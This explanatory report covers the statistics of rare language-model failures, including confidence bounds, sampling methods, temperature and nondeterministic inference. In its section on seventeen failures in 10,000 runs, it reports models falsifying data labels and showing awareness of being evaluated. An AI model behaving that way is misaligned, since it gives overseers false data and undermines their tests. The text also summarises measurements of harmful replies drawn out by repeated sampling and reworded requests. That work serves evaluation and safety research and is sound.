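The estimate of GPT-5.4's rate of self-harm failures is based on about 26 failing replies in a sample of 700,000 turns. Few companies can grade anywhere near that many turns, and a smaller sample may contain no failures. A sample with no failures still limits how high the rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

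### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs $n$ trials. Each has the same probability $p$ of failing, and one trial's result has no effect on another's. The probability of exactly $k$ failures is then

$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Statisticians call this the binomial model. The probability of no failures is $(1-p)^n$, so a model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

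$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n runs can put a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. The bound is 1% after 300 runs without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. A bound of 1 in 100,000, the lowest rate on the car industry's reference card, takes 300,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

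The bound means that if the rate were 1% or higher, 300 runs would produce no failures at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. Lower rates can easily go undetected. The refund chatbot that invents a rule in 0.3% of exchanges would get through 300 of them without a failure 41% of the time.

A model can also fail the test even if it meets the 1% target. If its true rate is 0.5%, 300 runs will include at least one failure 78% of the time. For a 90% chance of no failures, the true rate has to be about 0.035%. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. The team should decide on the number of runs in advance, because testing until the result looks good makes the bound too low.

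### Intervals for small counts

When a test does find failures, the usual way to show the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook formula takes the measured rate $\hat p$ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

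This works well with hundreds of failures but badly with a handful. One failure in 1,000 runs gives an interval from −0.1% to 0.3%, and no failures gives an interval of zero width.

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids both problems by using the binomial model directly. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more failures would have that probability. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about $3.7/n$. This is higher than the $3/n$ given by the rule of three because the interval leaves 2.5% in the upper tail instead of 5%.

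| Result | Measured rate | Clopper-Pearson interval | Jeffreys-smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 300 | 0% | 0% to 1.2% | 0.17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.15% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.18% | 0.105% |
| 26 in 700,000 | 0.0037% | 0.0024% to 0.0054% | 0.0038% |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the interval for 10 failures in 10,000 as an example, but misprints the upper limit as ten times too low. The last row is GPT-5.4's self-harm result. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.0050% lies inside that row's interval, so the apparent improvement between the two models could be due to chance.

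The relative width of the interval depends almost entirely on the number of failures, not the number of trials. Ten failures are enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two, and 100 failures to within about 20%. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 20% therefore takes about 10 million trials.

Jeffreys smoothing, in the last column, solves a different problem. Williams and colleagues wanted to express the error in each forecast as a ratio, which doesn't work if one of the rates is zero. They also scored forecasts by how probable they made the actual counts, and a forecast of exactly zero makes even one failure impossible. So they replaced $K$ failures in $N$ trials with

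$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}$$

This amounts to adding half a failure and half a success to the data. An older method, Laplace smoothing, adds one of each.

Smoothing is useful for ratios, logarithms and forecasts, but when a test finds no failures, the smoothed rate depends only on the number of runs and isn't a measurement. It is 0.5% after 100 runs and 0.005% after 10,000. For a worksheet, the upper bound is more informative.

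### Seventeen failures in 10,000 runs

Apollo Research's finding that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs gives a rate of 0.17%, with an interval from 0.10% to 0.27%. A small test could easily have missed this failure. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, the probability of finding nothing would have been

$$(1-0.0017)^{100} \approx 0.84$$

Apollo needed about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure once. For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 100 runs were more than enough, since OpenAI reports that it falsified labels in 36 of them. A test large enough for one model can be far too small for one that fails less often, and a team that reuses it could wrongly conclude that the failure has gone away.

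Apollo observed no failures in 20,000 runs that included a warning about the harm of inaccurate data. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the failure rate, less than a tenth of the rate without the warning.

Confidence intervals account only for chance, so extra runs wouldn't remove Apollo's doubts about evaluation awareness. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at a higher one.

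Finding a kind of failure that nobody has listed yet takes more data than checking for a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5%, they limited each type's chance of appearing fewer than ten times to 0.5%. In 700,000 turns, a type has to occur at a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000, or 20 expected cases, to meet that limit. The rule of three would have given 0.4 per 100,000. Their audit found no new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic, but it could have missed a new failure that occurred 2 times per 100,000 turns. There is also little evidence so far for the assumption about the audit beyond one fairly common behaviour, using the browser as a calculator, which the audit would have caught.

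### When trials aren't independent

The binomial model assumes that trials are independent. Real samples often contain many turns from one user or many runs of one prompt, and these tend to fail together.

Suppose the refund company grades 10,000 turns, ten from each of 1,000 users, and finds 40 failures. The textbook interval is 0.28% to 0.52%, which is about right if the failures came from 40 different users. But if they came from four users who asked about a discontinued fare and got wrong answers in all ten turns, the interval is too narrow. The company has in effect seen only four events, and a slightly different sample of users could have included one such user or eight.

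Clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed, correct for this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended them for language model tests. For each cluster $c$, such as one user's turns, let $d_c$ be the number of failures in the cluster minus the number it would have at the overall rate. With $n$ trials in total, Miller's formula then comes to approximately

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}$$

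Because of the squaring, one user with ten failures adds about 100 times as much to the sum as a user with one failure, so the standard error grows when failures come in groups. In the example with four users, it rises from 0.06 to 0.20 percentage points, and the interval becomes 0.01% to 0.79%. Four affected users are also too few for the textbook formula. Treating users as the trials and reporting a Clopper-Pearson interval for 4 in 1,000, which is 0.11% to 1.0% of users, would be safer.

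Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The correction was largest for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. The 9,622 questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error almost doubled on MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths questions in several languages, but rose by 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the correction varies this much, a team needs to calculate it from its own data.

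*evalci* (2026), a Python library that calculates these errors, attributes Miller's threefold increase to running the same item repeatedly. Miller's figure comes from questions that share a passage, not from repeated runs, although the same formula applies to both.

When a team runs each prompt several times, Miller recommends averaging the results for each prompt and then calculating the standard error across those averages. Once the averages are reasonably stable, more runs of the same prompts hardly help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. For a fixed number of runs, the team will get the most precise overall rate by running as many different prompts as possible once each.

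The clustered formula doesn't help when there are no failures, because it gives zero. A tester can instead get a cautious bound by counting clusters rather than runs. Suppose a tester runs 30 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the test amounts to 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. If runs of the same prompt are independent, the test amounts to 300 trials, and the bound is about 1%. The right bound is usually somewhere between the two.

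### Sampling where failures are likely

Most turns in a random sample are very unlikely to produce a given rare failure. For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which oversamples the riskier turns and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

Suppose 2% of the refund company's turns concern refunds, and the chatbot invents a rule in 1% of those. A random sample of 10,000 turns would include about 200 refund questions and two failures. If the engineers instead grade 5,000 refund turns and 5,000 others, they should find about 50 failures. They then weight each group by its real share of traffic:

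$$0.02 \times 1\% + 0.98 \times 0\% = 0.02\%$$

This is a much more precise estimate of failures on refund questions. But the 5,000 other turns only show that the failure rate outside refund questions is below 0.06%. Non-refund turns make up 98% of the traffic, so they could still contain three times as many failures as the refund questions. Stratified sampling works best when the team has good reason to think the failure is rare outside the oversampled group.

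### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Running a prompt many times adds little to an overall rate, but it does show how likely that prompt is to cause a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of prompts and estimate each one's failure probability $p$.
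2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score: $\log S = a\psi + b$.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

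The result is a forecast of the failure probability of the worst prompt among $n$. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-worst fails once in $10^4$ runs and the worst once in $10^3$. Moving from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% has cut the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, each further tenfold step cuts it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then to 1.69. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail about once in $10^{1.69}$ runs, or 2% of the time. (The real method would use all ten points.)

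The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose tail is a straight line on these axes. They justify this partly by analogy with how models improve with more training, which is suggestive but doesn't prove the assumption.

They tested the method on prompts that another model had written to seek dangerous information. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of those errors were differences between tiny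 probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in $n$ replies, which is closer to what a safety team needs than the worst prompt's failure probability, since that probability isn't an occurrence rate. The forecasts made from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, enough to span several ranks of an occurrence scale.

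The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the sample, which fails if attackers adapt or customers start using the product differently. It also depends heavily on ten prompts, and a small sample may not reach the part of the tail where the line becomes straight. To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed piece of text, rather than any harmful reply. In a smaller experiment that counted actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's failure probability would exceed one half. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000.

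### Importance sampling

Estimating the failure probability of a prompt that fails once in 10,000 runs takes tens of thousands of runs, and a team may have thousands of prompts. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing samples from a substitute distribution in which failures are common, then giving each failure less weight to make up for it. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a sample under the real distribution, $q(x)$ its probability under the substitute, and $h(x)$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

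$$\hat F = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose a bad reply is 1,000 times as likely under the substitute model as under the real one. If 50 of 500 samples from the substitute are bad, each bad sample counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is therefore 0.05 failures in 500 samples, or 1 in 10,000. Drawing 500 samples from the real model would probably have produced no failures.

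Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the general problem for language models, which they called low probability estimation. They asked how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice of tiny models. They set the temperature to zero, so all the randomness came from the inputs. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs per case to find the true rates, and chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then tested how well different methods could estimate those rates with only 65,536 runs of the model each.

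Their importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the chosen token more likely. They compared these with a method that can estimate the token's probability without finding any failures. It records the model's internal state on $n$ ordinary inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines the parts in all $n^2$ ways. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the token. It is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

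Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but it doesn't work when inputs that cause failures are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns each input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to calculate.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the model's replies instead of its inputs. They keep the prompt fixed, draw replies from a modified copy of the model that fails more often, and reweight them. They choose the copy's settings to keep the estimate's variance low. If the copy fails too readily, or in different ways from the original, a few samples get very large weights and make the estimate unstable.

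For five small open models, the method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary runs. It also worked for hallucination on 20 leading questions, but it saved fewer samples there because those failures were more common. For the rarest failures, even 10,000 runs gave an imprecise estimate to compare against, as the wide interval around ten failures shows.

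In the ordinary runs, testing each request only once also missed many possible failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to how often a deployment fails. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's failure probability went from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. A team therefore needs estimates for many prompts, which it can use to make a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues got good forecasts for unseen prompts from 30% of their rewordings, but the unseen prompts were mostly rewordings of the same requests,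 and prompts from new customers would vary more.

This form of importance sampling needs the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't use the method. It also relies on a grader, whose mistakes carry over into the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

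### Rates too low to test

Safety engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that statistical methods can't establish the failure rates life-critical software needs, because they require impractical amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that a requirement of less than one failure per billion hours for some safety-critical systems prompted their work on the problem. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take 340 years.

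Butler and Finelli also looked at two possible shortcuts. The first, reliability growth modeling, uses the record of past bugs and fixes to predict future failures, but they found that it still requires excessive testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among the versions' outputs, which helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently. Using three language models to check one another has the same limitation, because they may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

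In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini distinguished between achieving a very low failure rate and demonstrating it. A system may be that reliable even though nobody can show it by testing. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, yet it recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

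A clean record is also weaker evidence about future runs than it may seem. If a team initially treats every failure rate as equally likely and then sees 300,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 300,000 will all be clean is only about one half.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a company can run thousands of conversations at once. A large developer can establish a bound of 1 in 100,000 with 300,000 clean runs, but a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag about 1,500 of them, and people would have to check those. A bound of 1 in a billion would take 3 billion clean runs, all on the same version of the model.

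If a worksheet row describes a failure so severe that one case in a billion is too many, the team needs some reason besides test results to believe it won't happen. The refund company, for example, could have ordinary software copy the refund rule from a database into the reply, so the model never writes the rule.

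## Why does the same prompt fail on one run and not on the next?

A language model can answer a question correctly ten times and get it wrong the eleventh. Most of this variation comes from sampling, the random draw that picks each token. Some remains even at temperature zero, which turns off random sampling.

The amount of variation between runs is separate from the effect of randomness on the average failure rate. For example, a setting can make every answer repeatable without changing that average.

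### One wrong token at three temperatures

Suppose the refund chatbot is about to name a time limit. At temperature 1, the right number has a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At 0.7, the wrong number's probability becomes

$$\frac{0.1^{1/0.7}}{0.1^{1/0.7}+0.9^{1/0.7}} \approx 0.04$$

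At zero, the wrong number can't appear at all. But on some questions the wrong number may be the model's favourite. Suppose a test has 80 questions like the first, and 20 on which the wrong number has a probability of 60% at temperature 1:

| Chance of a wrong number | $T=0$ | $T=0.7$ | $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 questions where the right number is the favourite | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| 20 questions where a wrong number is the favourite | 100% | 64% | 60% |
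| Average over all 100 | 20% | 16% | 20% |

The average chance of failure is the same at temperatures 0 and 1, although the chance differs on every question. The lower average at 0.7 depends on the numbers in the example. If a wrong number were the most likely answer on half of the questions, the average would be 50% at 0 and about 35% at both 0.7 and 1.

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) always picks the most likely token, so in theory each prompt fails either every time or never. Suppose a member of staff picks one of the 100 questions at random and asks it ten times. The chance of at least one wrong answer is 20% at temperature zero and 72% at temperature 1, even though the error rate per reply is the same.

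### Does a higher temperature cause more errors?

In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as maths, law and medicine. Each model answered 100 questions ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1, and GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question exam. They found no statistically significant change in accuracy across these temperatures for any model.

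Temperature could still have a small effect. For most of the models, accuracy fell slightly as the temperature rose, but 100 questions are too few to confirm a difference of a few points. The questions were also the same at every temperature, but the statistical test treated them as unrelated groups, which made a small change harder to detect.

Two of the ten subjects in the longer exam, analytical reasoning for law school and SAT maths, did show significant differences. Renze and Guven traced these to the all-or-nothing results at temperature zero. Accuracy on individual questions changed a lot between temperatures, but the overall average stayed about the same, much as in the example above.

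Higher settings are another matter. Above 1, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6.

These results may not carry over to a chatbot that writes long answers. Random sampling can introduce a false claim at many points in a reply of several hundred tokens, whereas a multiple-choice question requires only one correct final letter. Renze and Guven cite earlier studies in which temperature did affect code generation and engineering exams. They also repeat the common view that higher temperatures cause more hallucination, but their exam didn't measure invented facts.

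In the clearest comparison so far for harmful output, Angell and colleagues found that many more requests produced a harmful reply at least once in 10,000 random samples than in a single greedy run. This doesn't show that sampling raises the average rate by a similar amount, because a request that fails once in 10,000 samples counts as a failure in that comparison but adds almost nothing to the rate per reply.

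Renze and Guven recommend temperature zero for solving problems because it makes results more repeatable without reducing accuracy. A team that wants to know how often a model fails in use should instead test at the temperature its product uses. Some reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so the team has to measure their failure rate at the provider's setting.

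### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers store most fractions to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

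Language models usually run on number formats nearly this coarse. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores 1.00012 as exactly 1. The 32-bit format FP32 stores the same number with an error of about 0.00000004.

Rounding alone wouldn't make the output vary if the additions always happened in the same order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, explains why the order changes:

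1. A server processes requests from several users together, in a batch.
2. The number of requests in the batch depends on how busy the service is.
3. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split long sums into pieces so that many processor cores can share the work. They split them differently for different batch sizes.
4. The pieces round differently, so the scores for the next token shift slightly.

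Other people's traffic can therefore change the answer to a customer's question, even though no information passes between them.

The shift usually doesn't change which token the model chooses, because one token is much more probable than the rest, but it can change the choice when two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the model chose "know" in one run, with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another run, it chose "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". Every later token depends on that choice, so the two answers can differ completely from that point on.

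Many engineers instead blame parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, and Yuan and colleagues also say that the order of the additions depends on how the processor schedules its work. Thinking Machines disagrees, because the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gives an identical result every time. In its account, a server would repeat its answers exactly if it received the same set of requests, but no single user can arrange that. Yuan and colleagues' measurements fit this account too, since they varied batch size, among other things.

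Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the answers give Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels make the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

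Companies that run an open model themselves can use this kind of fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes similar work on SGLang, a widely used program for running open models, where a cache that reuses earlier calculations is another source of variation. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) lists two newer methods, LLM-42 and CoRun, that also try to reduce the variation at its source. A company that rents its model can't install any of these and depends on what the provider offers.

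*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* also argues that a business doesn't need identical text from every call, as long as the variation doesn't change what its process does. In the Feynman answers, for example, both versions of the birthplace are true because Queens is part of New York City. A grader looking for false claims should mark them the same, so eighty different texts could all have the same failure status.

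### How far scores move between identical runs

The variation often changes whether an answer is right. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models, all since replaced, eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each set ten times at temperature zero, with the same random seed and inputs. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

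The results for individual questions varied far more. These are the figures for 100 questions on college maths, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Model | Right in at least one run | Accuracy of the median run | Right in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 69% | 44% |
| Llama-3-70B | 85% | 54.5% | 22% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75% | 31.5% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% | 38% | 34% |

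GPT-4o got 44 of the 100 questions right in some runs and wrong in others. If each of those 44 answers were an independent coin flip, the best and worst of ten runs would typically differ by about ten points, similar to the swings Atil and colleagues saw. The overall score is much steadier than the individual answers because gains on some questions partly offset losses on others.

The gap between the first and last columns is therefore a poor measure of how much a benchmark score varies between runs. Atil and colleagues define the two quantities separately, but in their discussion they describe Mixtral's 72-point gap as the difference between its highest and lowest accuracy. If scores differed by at most 15 points between runs, no single run scored 75% or 3%.

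Results were much more stable on easy tasks. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o got 99.6% of the questions right in all ten runs. Longer answers, which give near ties more chances to occur, varied more. When Atil and colleagues ran the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, it gave the same results every time. That fits the explanation about batches, although they could only speculate about what happened on the hosted services.

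Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. The largest effect was on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in the AIME'24 maths competition. Across the set-ups, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 questions, so 9.15 points is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about one point.

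Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling randomly, running each question several times, and reporting the average with error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend 32-bit precision (FP32). They also built a version of the software that stores the model in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32 bits.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several processors and models and found that rounding also affects output at temperatures above zero. The effect was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In the refund example, rounding would barely affect the 80 questions where the wrong number has a probability of 10%, but it could matter for the other 20. Even for those 20, the average failure rate at temperature 1 will barely change if rounding raises the wrong number's probability about as often as it lowers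 it.

The newest models still vary in their answers to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts in groups of four related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. But those five passed only 85.8% of the groups on average when they had to be right on every run and every version of a question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, passing 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

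The best model failed at least once in 7.6% of question groups. Each group gives the model several chances to fail, so Rojas is wrong to conclude that it still fails about one in 13 easy questions. The measure also mixes reruns of one prompt with changes to the prompt, so we can't tell from it how much of the inconsistency is random. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so ordinary easy questions should cause fewer failures.

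### Answers that change from one day to the next

Customers see this variation over days and weeks, while other things are also changing. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and published its first results in October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff assessed by hand repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

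Full Fact counts an answer as consistent if it stays materially the same over time and when someone words the question differently. A failure could therefore come from sampling, the wording, new search results or a change to the model.

An earlier Full Fact trial shows how hard these causes are to separate. From February 2026, its reporters asked several models about claims they were checking, then asked again after publishing their articles. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair window for a real one corrected itself after the article appeared. Two Gemini models kept saying that a fake image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, was real. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

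Some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, so those changes probably weren't due to chance. Grok's new error might have been due to chance. With only one answer before and one after, nobody can tell whether Grok would have made the same error if asked again in the first round.

Google objected that Full Fact had used old models through a channel for developers, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact contacted it about the errors, so the website may have drawn on articles that weren't available during the first test.

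Asking each question several times a day would help distinguish luck from a real change. If a chatbot gets a question wrong in four of ten tries on Sunday and three of ten on Monday, one wrong answer on Sunday followed by one right answer on Monday is luck. If it fails all ten times on Sunday and never on Monday, something has changed.

### Separating the prompt from the luck of the draw

Repeated runs also let a tester divide the variation in results into two parts. Some prompts are harder than others, which is the between-prompt part, and the same prompt can give different results, which is the within-prompt part. If prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the average of these probabilities is $F$, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is

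$$F(1-F) = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big[(p_i-F)^2\big]}_{B\text{, between prompts}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{W\text{, within prompts}}$$

Take the refund example at temperature 1, where 80% of questions fail 10% of the time and 20% fail 60% of the time. The average rate is 20%, and the two parts are

$$B = 0.8\times(0.1-0.2)^2 + 0.2\times(0.6-0.2)^2 = 0.04$$

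$$W = 0.8\times 0.1\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.6\times 0.4 = 0.12$$

Three quarters of the variance comes from random differences between runs of the same prompt. At temperature zero, if the output really is deterministic, the within-prompt variance $W$ is zero and the between-prompt variance $B$ is 0.16, so all the variance comes from the choice of questions.

If a team draws $m$ questions at random and runs each one $k$ times, the standard error of its estimated failure rate is

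$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(B+\frac{W}{k}\right)}$$

| Test | Replies to grade | Standard error at $T=1$ | Standard error at $T=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 100 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 questions, ten times each | 1,000 | 2.3 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 questions, once each | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

As Miller's advice implies, new questions improve the overall estimate more than repeats do. Repeats are more useful for checking whether a change to the chatbot has worked. If the team runs the same 100 questions before and after the change, differences between prompts largely cancel out, and most of the remaining error comes from random variation between runs of the same prompt. With one run per question, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4.9 points even if the change had no effect, so a real drop in the failure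 rate from 20% to 15% could easily go unnoticed. With ten runs per question, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and the same improvement would stand out.

The team doesn't know the $p_i$, so it estimates each one by $\hat p_i$, the share of that prompt's runs that failed. The average of $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$, multiplied by $k/(k-1)$, estimates $W$. The variance of the $\hat p_i$ across prompts, minus $W/k$, estimates $B$. Without that subtraction, the estimate of $B$ would include differences between prompts that came from luck rather than difficulty. The team should also spread the runs over busy and quiet hours, since the batch size may affect the results.

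The split between $B$ and $W$ also helps a team decide what to fix. If a few questions fail nearly every time, the team can look for what they have in common, such as a missing page. If many questions each fail occasionally, a check on every reply is more likely to help, because there may be no particular question to fix.

Software teams often keep a list of past failures and retest them after every change. With a language model, passing every test once is weak evidence that the failures are fixed, because a question that still fails 10% of the time will usually pass.

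## Do failure rates differ between languages?

Most published failure rates come from English prompts, so they may not apply to a company whose customers write in other languages. Studies disagree about whether models hallucinate more in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. Recent tests for harmful output show small gaps between English and other major languages, but few cover low-resource ones.

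Hallucinations and harmful output also have different likely causes. A fact that appears on thousands of English web pages may appear on one Swahili page or none. According to Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts, a model is then more likely to make errors in Swahili, unless it can carry knowledge over from English. Harmful output depends more on safety training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that developers designed most safety training methods mainly for English and other well-resourced languages.

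### Hallucination in 30 languages

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, estimated hallucination rates for 11 small open models, all since replaced, in 30 languages. People couldn't check that much text, so the researchers built a detector:

1. They took about 30,000 English passages with machine-made errors, translated them by machine into the 30 languages, and trained a model to mark each token as hallucinated or not.
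2. They had GPT-4 write test answers in every language and insert errors on purpose. These gave the detector's precision and recall for each language.
3. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles in those languages. The 11 models answered them, and the detector compared each answer with the article.
4. The researchers corrected the number of flagged tokens for the detector's mistakes.

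If the detector flags $H$ of $N$ tokens, with precision $P$ and recall $R$, the corrected rate is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{P\,H}{R\,N}$$

Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. Then 600 of the flagged tokens are real errors. Those 600 are 75% of all the real errors, so there are 800 errors in total, a rate of 8%.

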